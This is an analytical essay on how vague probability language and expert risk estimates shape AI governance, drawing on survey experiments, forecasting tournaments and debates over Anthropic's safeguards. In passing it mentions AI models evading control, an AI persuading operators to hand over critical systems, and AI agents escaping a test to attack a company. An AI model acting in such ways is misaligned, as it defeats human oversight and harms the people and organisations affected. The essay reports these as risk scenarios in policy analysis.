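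Anthropic added safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out a danger, but in 2026 it proposed that the government should have to show that a danger exists before blocking a model. These positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because blocking a model is far more disruptive than adding classifiers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had no way to limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it disabled the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after it imposed them.

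Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the company's draft bill in a statement reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and wanted a safeguard against its abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to. He compared the proposal to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers.

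Mowshowitz replies that this comparison supports a quicker remedy, because under workplace law the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wants the government to block a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, since some mistakes with advanced AI may be permanent. But he also thinks the June episode did lasting damage to America's relations with its allies and to the reputation of its technology, so a block isn't fully reversible either. He recommends a formal procedure with a quick court challenge, which would limit that damage. It would also let the standard of evidence rise with the harm a block does. "We can't rule it out" might justify a block of a few days, but the government would need much better evidence to keep the model off the market for a year.

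### Is anything ever ruled out?

The obvious objection to acting on "cannot rule out" is that the phrase applies to almost everything. Nobody can prove that a chatbot will never contribute to a disaster. If the phrase applies to every model, it gives no reason to treat one differently from another, and a regulator who wanted to stop a company could always cite it.

Anthropic's use of the phrase in 2025 did have limits, because the company had defined a specific ability and had tests that a weaker model would fail. It released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 with only the ordinary safeguards, because Sonnet 4's results were not close to the threshold. It also determined that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4 protections.

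Legislators can't yet rely on such tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for assessing severe risks and that "severe risk" is undefined. If Congress wrote "cannot rule out" into law today, each developer would in effect decide how thoroughly to test its own models. The phrase will also become less useful as models improve, because eventually every new model will do well on the proxy tasks, and every release would then need the same safeguards. The public could accept that if the safeguards stayed cheap, but "cannot rule out" would be a poor reason to block a model.

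Hansson's warning that people can construct unlimited "mere possibility" arguments also applies to safeguards, since small precautions against a thousand imaginable dangers add up to a large burden. California's lawmakers dealt with this by using a closed list. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control, and developers don't have to rule out anything else.

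Hansson's other test is to look for an equally plausible possibility on the opposite side. In this case, a classifier that stops a would-be poisoner could also stop a scientist working on a vaccine. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions, but researchers still face some paperwork, and those without an established relationship with the company are worse off. These burdens are real, but it is hard to see them as equal to the harm of an engineered disease.

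Some critics would rather wait for evidence. Ball's (2025) draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, includes a three-year "national learning period" meant to prevent "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations" in the states. Precautionary rules tend to outlast the doubts that prompted them, and legislatures are slower than companies to admit that a safeguard was unnecessary. Waiting makes sense for harms that people can notice early and correct, such as those from a biased hiring tool, but much less sense for a pathogen that spreads between people, because it would take an outbreak to settle the question.

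## Does the ambiguity change what governments put first?

An official who reads "could" in a briefing may assume a probability without noticing and then spend money based on it, whereas a regulator who writes "cannot rule out" into a law knows that no one has given a probability. Vague wording might distort a government's priorities in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

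### Two officials, one sentence

Suppose two officials read that AI could bring down the payment system. Each must decide whether to buy a safeguard that costs 2 billion and is worth buying if the chance of such an attack is above 1%. One takes "could" to mean that nobody can rule the attack out, puts the chance at 0.5%, and rejects the safeguard. The other takes it to mean that things may go either way, puts the chance at 50%, and buys it. Both readings are realistic, since the numbers people give for "possible" cluster near zero and near 50%.

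At 0.5%, the safeguard averts only 1 billion of expected loss, so the sceptical official turns it down. At 50% it averts 100 billion, so the alarmed official buys it. If the analyst who wrote the sentence meant 5%, the safeguard averts 10 billion, and the sceptic has made an expensive mistake. The alarmed official was right to buy it, but only because it was cheap. If it had cost 30 billion, the threshold would have been 15%, and the alarmed official would still have bought it, paying three times what it was worth.

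The two readings lead to different decisions only when the threshold for acting lies between them. Vague wording therefore does the most harm to decisions about expensive measures and to choices between proposals that compete for the same money.

Surveys show that readers' numbers differ this much, but not that officials base spending on those numbers. A finance ministry would normally ask for an estimate before it approved 2 billion. But the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff learned what Kent meant by "serious possibility" only because he happened to ask, several days after the intelligence estimate came out.

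### When the outcome is frightening

An official who knows how likely an outcome is may still not use that probability. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that when an outcome stirs strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. This differs from overestimating the risk. After a plane crash, some people overestimate how common crashes are, while others show probability neglect by refusing to fly even though they accept that the risk is tiny.

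Sunstein's clearest evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imagined experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome. The bad outcome was losing $20 for some people and a painful but harmless electric shock for others. The table gives the median answers.

| Bad outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance |
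|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money are fairly sensible, since a 99% chance of losing $20 is an average loss of $19.80. The answers about the shock are not sensible, because someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one.

Sunstein ran his own test, asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and the description of the cancer was either plain or gruesome. The tenfold increase in risk raised the average amount students said they would pay from $71 to $194 (173%) with the plain description, and from $133 to $241 (81%) with the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted a smaller increase with the gruesome description, but the difference between the two increases was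 not statistically significant, and groups of about twenty students were too small to settle the question. Even with the plain description, the average rose far less than tenfold.

Other researchers have challenged the idea in three ways. Rottenstreich and Hsee also found that people preferred an unexciting prize to an emotionally appealing one when the prize was certain, but preferred the appealing one when the chance was small. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an open-science group's database of repeated experiments, reports that a large replication project in 2018 found a very small effect in the opposite direction. That counts against the general theory, though the project repeated the prize experiment and not the one on shocks.

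*Valuing Money and Things* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on emotion. People can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability, because both are numbers, but they can't easily multiply a shock by 1%. If that is right, even calm ministers will have the same trouble with "loss of control of an AI system", because it isn't stated as a sum of money.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, criticised a later Sunstein book that treats many public fears as irrational. They think people's views of risk depend heavily on their cultural values. If they are right, two people may react differently to "AI could cause a disaster" because one distrusts large companies and the other regulators, and giving them a percentage might not bring their views closer.

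Probability neglect weakens the case for blaming the word "could". The people who imagined the electric shock were given exact odds and hardly used them. If ministers react to AI catastrophes in the same way, changing "could" to "a 2% chance" won't make much difference. Sunstein thinks people attend to probability more when they can see what they would have to give up for a precaution. He cites evidence that frequent flyers are less willing to spend money or wait longer for a small reduction in the risk of a crash. A finance minister may take more notice of the 2% than a voter does, because the minister has to find the money. But *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* argues that governments overreact too, partly because they have to respond to the public and partly because of their own tendencies.

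### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

The wording of a probability can also push a reader towards a decision, even when the number it describes stays the same. The psychologists Teigen and Brun showed that such wording draws attention either to an event happening or to its not happening, which researchers call *directionality*. One way to find a phrase's direction is to ask people to finish a sentence containing it. "A small chance" and "unlikely" might both describe a 20% chance, but "There is a small chance of a flood, because..." invites a reason to expect one, such as heavy rain, while "A flood is unlikely, because..." invites a reason not to, such as distance from the river.

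Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested this in eight experiments with 4,150 people (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). In one experiment, 481 British residents took "unlikely" to mean a chance of about 24% and "there is a small possibility" to mean about 19%. But 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the event might not happen, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". Of those who saw "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist who used the phrase disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% of those who saw "a small possibility".

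In another experiment, people read one of several versions of an IPCC statement that global warming would reach 3°C. The table shows how they responded.

| Wording | Scientists (out of 100) people thought would agree | People who focused on its happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" | 59 | 75% |
| "A 10–33% probability" | 62 | 79% |

By the IPCC's definitions, these are nearly the same statement. Percentages worked like "a small probability", even though the number was low. The wording made no clear difference to how concerned people were in this experiment, but in a later one "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". The evidence closest to a real decision comes from an earlier study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, in which players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when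 it was described as having "a small probability".

These participants were members of the public, and the researchers say nobody yet knows whether policymakers respond in the same way. If they do, a warning's place on the agenda may depend on a stylistic choice. The NCSC called fully automated cyber attacks by 2027 "unlikely", meaning a 25–35% chance. If it had written "there is a 25–35% chance that someone will develop them", the forecast would have been identical, but more readers would probably have thought about how to prepare. This looks like the same effect Kent encountered when readers dismissed a grave event with a 30% chance after he called it improbable.

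"Could" presumably draws attention to the chance that an event will happen, as "a small possibility" does. So one department can write that AI "could" cause mass unemployment and another that this is "unlikely", even if they agree completely about the odds.

Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that readers treat this direction as advice. They asked 258 people, and then another 601, to imagine a financial adviser who said either that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the larger experiment). Participants rated the adviser who gave a number as more credible when they learned that the stock had risen, and the adviser who said "unlikely" as more credible when they learned that it had fallen. For high probabilities, the choice between words and numbers made no difference.

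Collins and Mandel explain this by saying that "unlikely" sounded like a recommendation not to buy, so people judged the adviser by whether the recommendation had turned out well. Once the researchers allowed for that, the size of the forecast error had almost no connection with the adviser's credibility. Readers also rated "unlikely" as clearer about what to do than about the probability, and percentages as clearer about the probability than about what to do. On average they took "unlikely" to mean 48%, compared with 16% in the older studies that Mosteller and Youtz pooled.

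A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean "not worth preparing for" misses the advice to prepare anyway. This may be part of what went wrong with the estimate about missiles in Cuba, which Robert Kennedy remembered as ruling them out.

### Percentages in front of officials

Some intelligence analysts feared that percentages make a hunch look solid. If they do, they should also encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers at about the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

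In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces. Half saw the odds in words from a seven-step scale and half saw percentages. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in a certain compound in Syria, and "very likely" (80%) that special forces could get them out alive if they were there. There was an "even chance" (50%) that American soldiers would be hurt. Participants rated their support for the raid, and for waiting for more information, from 1 to 7.

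Percentages made people more cautious. Among the 199 officials who saw only this version, average support for the raid fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with percentages, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Online participants were also less willing to act when they saw percentages, by an average of 0.45 points across all the scenarios. The effect was weaker among the other 208 officials, who read all three proposals. Their support fell clearly only in the same version of the rescue, by 0.92 points, and their overall change of 0.10 could easily have been due to chance.

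Friedman and colleagues don't know why percentages had this effect. One possibility is that readers can multiply percentages. The chance that the hostages are in the compound and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%, barely better than a coin toss, but "likely" and "very likely" sound much better. Another possibility, which the researchers raise, is that people dislike basing a decision on numbers, in which case the extra caution isn't a sign of better judgement.

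The experiment shows that the form of a probability can change what officials support, but the result is hard to apply to AI. The words came from a fixed scale that participants could see, so the experiment compared "likely" with 65% and did not test "could" on its own. The questions were also about risky military action. In AI policy, it isn't obvious whether the risky action is releasing a model or blocking it, so the result doesn't show whether percentages would lead to more regulation or less.

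In the second experiment, participants estimated the odds themselves on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some used percentages and others used the seven words, which the researchers converted for comparison into the average number that people attached to each word. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, mainly because their estimates were too close to certainty. On average they were 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials who used words. The gap depended on how the researchers converted the words, and it shrank to 8% when they used Directive 203's bands. Most of it came from the weakest estimators. Officials with better than median scores showed no significant difference.

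Overconfidence of this kind could directly affect priorities. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack on the payment system at 0.5% when it should be 3%, the safeguard falls below its 1% threshold, and the precise number misleads the minister as badly as a vague word would have. Training seems to help, though. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

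### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

El Louadi's complaint that speculation draws attention away from present harms is common. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The paper's title sums up a reply, which is that the bigger a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

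A House of Lords committee took a middle position. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, but that catastrophic risks, though less likely, could not be ruled out. Policymakers can use "less likely" to rank the risks by probability, but to divide a budget between them they would also need some idea of how much less likely the catastrophes are and how much worse they would be.

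Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this kind of distraction happens to individual readers. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none.

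The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Only one result suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found no such fall. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

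In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi combined possibility and probability in one question, asking people to rate "how likely you think it is AI will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone who thinks AI is capable of causing a disaster, but very unlikely to cause one, can't answer that properly. Hoes and Gilardi worried that the question mixed likelihood with impact, so from the second experiment on they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it occurred.

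The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction leaves less for bias. But they measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. A minister's time, a regulator's staff and a research budget are fixed, and members of parliament can't spend the same hour on both extinction and biased hiring software. Hoes was careful about this. The University of Zurich quotes her as saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems.

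*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the charge that does concern institutions, which holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that these distract from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which in turn caused the worry about existential risk. It also questions whether more investment must distract from present harms. It finds more merit in the complaint that technology executives resist regulation while recommending self-regulation, but executives can do that with or without talk of extinction.

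### Warnings people ignore and promises they believe

Vague odds can also lead people to do too little. Sunstein describes research on insurance in which people treated risks below a certain level as if they were zero, and paid far more than the average loss to insure against risks above it. In one study, people learned that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per car trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Ignoring a tiny risk may be reasonable for one person, but governments deal with whole populations. If 200 million people each face a one in 500,000 chance of death, about 400 of them will die.

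A reader who already considers an AI risk "practically zero" will probably not change their mind because of another sentence saying it "could" happen. Sunstein thinks examples work better, and writes in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of cases in which things did go wrong. People are therefore less likely to protect themselves against unprecedented dangers, which have no such cases.

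Some campaigners think warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that people worry more about AI when they hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. If both claims are right, vague talk of catastrophe draws less attention away from present harms than its critics fear, and is less useful to people who want governments to prevent a catastrophe.

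Vagueness makes promises more persuasive too. Sunstein notes that people neglect probability when they vividly imagine a good outcome, just as they do with a frightening one, which helps explain why lotteries sell. One ticket buyer, told that the odds were one in 76 million, replied, "It's just a number. I'll win." Cures for cancer and £47 billion a year are also attractive outcomes, and the UK government published the £47 billion figure without saying how likely it was. The face cream experiments suggest that sellers do better by saying a product "can" work than by giving its actual success rate.

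A government that demands odds from people who warn about AI, but not from people who sell it, will tend to overspend on AI products. Copilot may well be worth buying for the NHS, but a health minister comparing it with extra nurses needs to know the expected saving. The claim that it "could save millions of hours" gives only the size of a possible saving, without its probability.

### From a misread word to a budget

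None of these experiments traces a real AI budget, law or policy agenda to a misread likelihood. They used volunteers or officials on a course, and most of the decisions were imaginary. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, says that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide well-documented harms. Even if they are right, someone would still have to show that vague odds were the cause, since lobbying or the news might have had the same effect.

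To trace a decision to a misreading, a researcher would need the sentence the official read, the odds its writer meant, the odds the official understood, and some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. For the Yugoslav estimate of 1951, we have all but the last, because Kent didn't record that the State Department did anything differently as a result of its misreading. For the NHS licences, there is a published "could" and a large purchase, but nobody has published the odds that the writer meant or that officials understood.

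The closest real cases come from outside AI. Sunstein points to probability neglect in American reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax. These cases suggest that governments can respond more to how bad an outcome would be than to how likely it is. But they depend on his interpretation of events afterwards, and vague wording may not have caused any of the reactions.

Clearer odds wouldn't produce agreement on priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 AI risks that worried them most for the years up to 2030. Only 27% of them picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Unsafe use of AI and overreliance on it ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth when specialists rated the severity of the risks. The study offers possible explanations, including that risks outside an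 expert's own field seem more striking and that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

Some American agencies can't prioritize a danger just because it is possible. Sunstein cites a 1980 case in which the leading opinion of the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to show a "significant" risk before it regulated. Significance depended partly on probability. An AI agency under the same rule would have to replace "could" with an estimate, which others could dispute. It also couldn't act on a danger whose probability nobody knew how to estimate.

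## Should writers put numbers on events without precedent?

Nobody has an agreed method for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but many people still give a number. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should disregard these numbers because they have to justify their decisions to the people they burden. If a minister cites someone's 10% estimate of extinction risk to stop companies from publishing models that anyone can download, the companies can fairly ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to people making such forecasts as research, or to companies using them.

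### Where a probability comes from

Most estimates of risk start from past cases. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as the *reference class*. Choosing a different group might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. In politics the choice is harder. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether somebody will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

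A good theory can make up for a lack of precedent. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing an AI would need to match people by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain, but that doesn't help them judge whether anyone could control such an AI.

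Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament. In one scenario, an AI persuades the operators of critical systems to hand over control. In another, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor saw nothing wrong with such speculation, but they didn't think it drew on any special knowledge.

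### Two forecasters who look the same

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't justify an estimate the forecaster can't explain, because being excellent at predicting elections doesn't show any skill at predicting alien landings. They also use a thought experiment to argue that you can't tell from a record whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

Suppose F and G each forecast a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that any event with a chance below 1%, even one in a million, gets 1%. F is the better forecaster, but how many forecasts would it take to show this from their scores?

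On the Brier score, someone who states q when the truth is p does worse by (q − p)² on average than someone who states p. G makes this mistake only on the one question in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%, and there the average penalty is a third of 0.01². Over all the questions, G's average score is therefore worse by

0.01 × 0.01² / 3 ≈ 0.00000033.

Luck moves the scores by much more. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts typically varies by √(0.1 / N). This shrinks to 0.00000033 only when N is about 900 billion, so they write of a trillion forecasts. The logarithmic score penalizes mistakes near zero more severely, because the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. G's average disadvantage is then about 0.01² / 4 = 0.000025, and the same calculation gives 160 million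 forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor round this to the order of a hundred million.

The arithmetic is correct only because F and G answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from questions on which they would have agreed. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, the rest of the noise cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough with either score. If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand are enough, because G's answers of 1% imply about ten events and only about five happen.

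So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable". But nobody has a thousand questions about events that resemble extinction by AI, so their argument about reference classes still holds, and it is the stronger of the two.

They also suspect the estimates tend to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and worry about extinction may draw people into forecasting. Biased election forecasters would find out after a few elections, but people who overestimate the risk of extinction get no such correction.

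### How far apart the estimates are

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They tried to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to examine why they disagreed. The institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a survey of a standing panel in May and June 2026.

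| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half of answers 0.25–12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, middle half of answers about 0–1% |
| Concerned participants in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical participants in the follow-up | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
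| Experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is slow | Median 2% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |

The rows describe different events. "Existential catastrophe" usually includes disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is far less severe than extinction. The 3% from 2022 and the 10% from 2026 therefore don't show that experts became three times as worried, especially since the 10% is conditional on rapid progress. The 2026 experts' overall figure presumably lies between 2% and 10%, depending on how likely they think rapid progress is.

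Even the form of the question can greatly change people's estimates. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Respondents can't have had a stable probability in mind that the survey simply recorded.

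Readers also differ over what the numbers imply. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her estimate of 15% as a sign of her optimism about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist at about a thousandth of that figure. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares the highest and lowest public estimates, Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's effectively zero. He surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other expects it to become an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more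 likely to read them. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the relative sizes of the two groups may not be typical.

### "Nobody can know" is not an estimate of zero

None of this shows that the risk is small. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee what AI will do, any more than people could foresee the effects of the printing press. He called existential risk "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that we should go ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to infer that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain.

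Alexander imagines astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help, because the items aren't equally likely. Past cases don't settle the probability either, because the rate depends on which cases are counted. Someone could argue that the rate is about 0% because about a hundred major inventions have failed to kill everyone, or that it is about 100% because whenever a more intelligent human species has appeared, it has wiped out its predecessor.

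Alexander estimated the risk at 33%, and complained that the phrase "distant possibility" let Cowen admit it and dismiss it at once. Cowen might have meant 1% or 10%, but he gave no figure for readers to dispute.

Alexander is less convincing about total ignorance. He thinks that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%. But if a person knows nothing about when AI will kill everyone, "in 2031", "in 2032" and "in 2033" would each get 50%, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to 150%. A person who knows nothing can't arrive at a number without first deciding how to divide up the possibilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he accepts that nobody is totally ignorant about AI. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, which should make the starting figure low, and that AI is more dangerous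 than a new way of cracking walnuts, which should make it higher than for most inventions. In the same post, he gives a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity before 2100.

### The number in the decision

A government that won't state a probability still has to decide which programmes to fund. Suppose a country of 70 million people values preventing one death at £2 million. The death of everyone in it would count as a loss of £140 trillion, ignoring foreigners and future generations. A £1 billion research programme that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth is worth the money if the risk is above 1 / (0.1 × 140,000), which is about 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000. A finance minister who rejects it because "nobody can know" is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the programme wouldn't work.

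Now suppose that halting AI development would cost the country £500 billion and halve the risk. The threshold is 500 / (0.5 × 140,000), or about 0.7%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below it, and the AI experts' 3% is well above it. The disagreement in the tournament therefore affects whether the halt is worth its cost, but not whether the cheap programme is.

This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, whose main concern is costly restrictions. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible, but such a policy may be far too weak if the risk is 3%, so governments should also check the higher end of the range.

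They also warn that some people give extinction an almost unlimited cost, because it would prevent all future lives. The threshold then falls towards zero, and any imaginable danger justifies any expense. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The £140 trillion figure above avoids this problem only by leaving out future people, which is a moral choice that can't be settled by forecasting.

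A refusal doesn't reveal an exact probability, since the minister might accept the danger but doubt that the programme would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, no probability of extinction, however high, would justify the restriction. But their claim is also a judgement of likelihood about something without precedent, so they should support it with the kind of evidence they demand from forecasters.

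### What people can do with a rough number

Defenders of these forecasts, who don't usually claim that 3% is accurate, value the numbers partly because other people can use them to find out what someone believes. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if hackers used AI to shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. If the sceptic had said "negligible", "more worried" and "unlikely", nobody could have found the inconsistency.

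Numbers also let people track how a forecast changes. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the combined forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. On 28 January, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", a phrase Kent banned. But forecasters had a lot of information, including the troops at the border and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, so the case is better evidence for putting numbers on political events than on extinction.

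Forecasters can approach the question of extinction by estimating the chance of events that might come before it. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. People will be able to score those forecasts against what happens, and a government can prepare for such an event without settling the argument about extinction.

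### Rules for possibilities

Some philosophers would let writers call an event possible without giving a number, as Kent did, but would hold such claims to stricter standards. Hansson has suggested asking whether an opposite possibility is equally plausible, how new the danger is, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system that people depend on.

Physicists have sometimes worried that a new particle accelerator might create a form of matter that swallowed the Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space had been striking the planet with as much energy or more for billions of years. Software that surpasses people at everything has no such precedent, and it could spread across borders in seconds and into systems that every economy needs. The danger from AI therefore deserves more attention than most imaginable ones. The case for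 that attention is weaker on Hansson's test of opposites, since a powerful AI could also save humanity from an engineered plague. Deciding whether that outcome is *equally* plausible means judging likelihood, so Hansson's method doesn't avoid probability entirely.

The philosopher Gregor Betz has worked on the same problem in climate science, where researchers often can't give reliable probabilities for the worst outcomes. If they call an outcome possible only after showing that it fits what they know, they may miss the true worst case. If they count every outcome that nobody has ruled out, the worst case can be almost anything. Betz proposes reporting the two groups separately, so that readers can tell which outcomes scientists have shown to be possible and which ones they just haven't ruled out.

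His distinction works well for AI. The break-in at Hugging Face made it an established possibility that AI agents will escape from a test and attack a company. RAND's researchers described extinction through a combination of engineered diseases and could not exclude it, though they did exclude extinction through today's nuclear weapons. Claims can move from one group to another as evidence arrives, so people can check them without percentages. But sorting claims this way doesn't show how to divide a budget among the possibilities that nobody has excluded.

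*Dark Speculation* proposes that one team write detailed disaster stories and a separate team of insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The teams would repeat the process, and decision-makers would use the combined results. The proposal is meant to address what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to infer future risks only from past ones.

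An American terrorism insurance programme provides a precedent. In 2024 it told insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. Insurers then had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and claims by injured workers.

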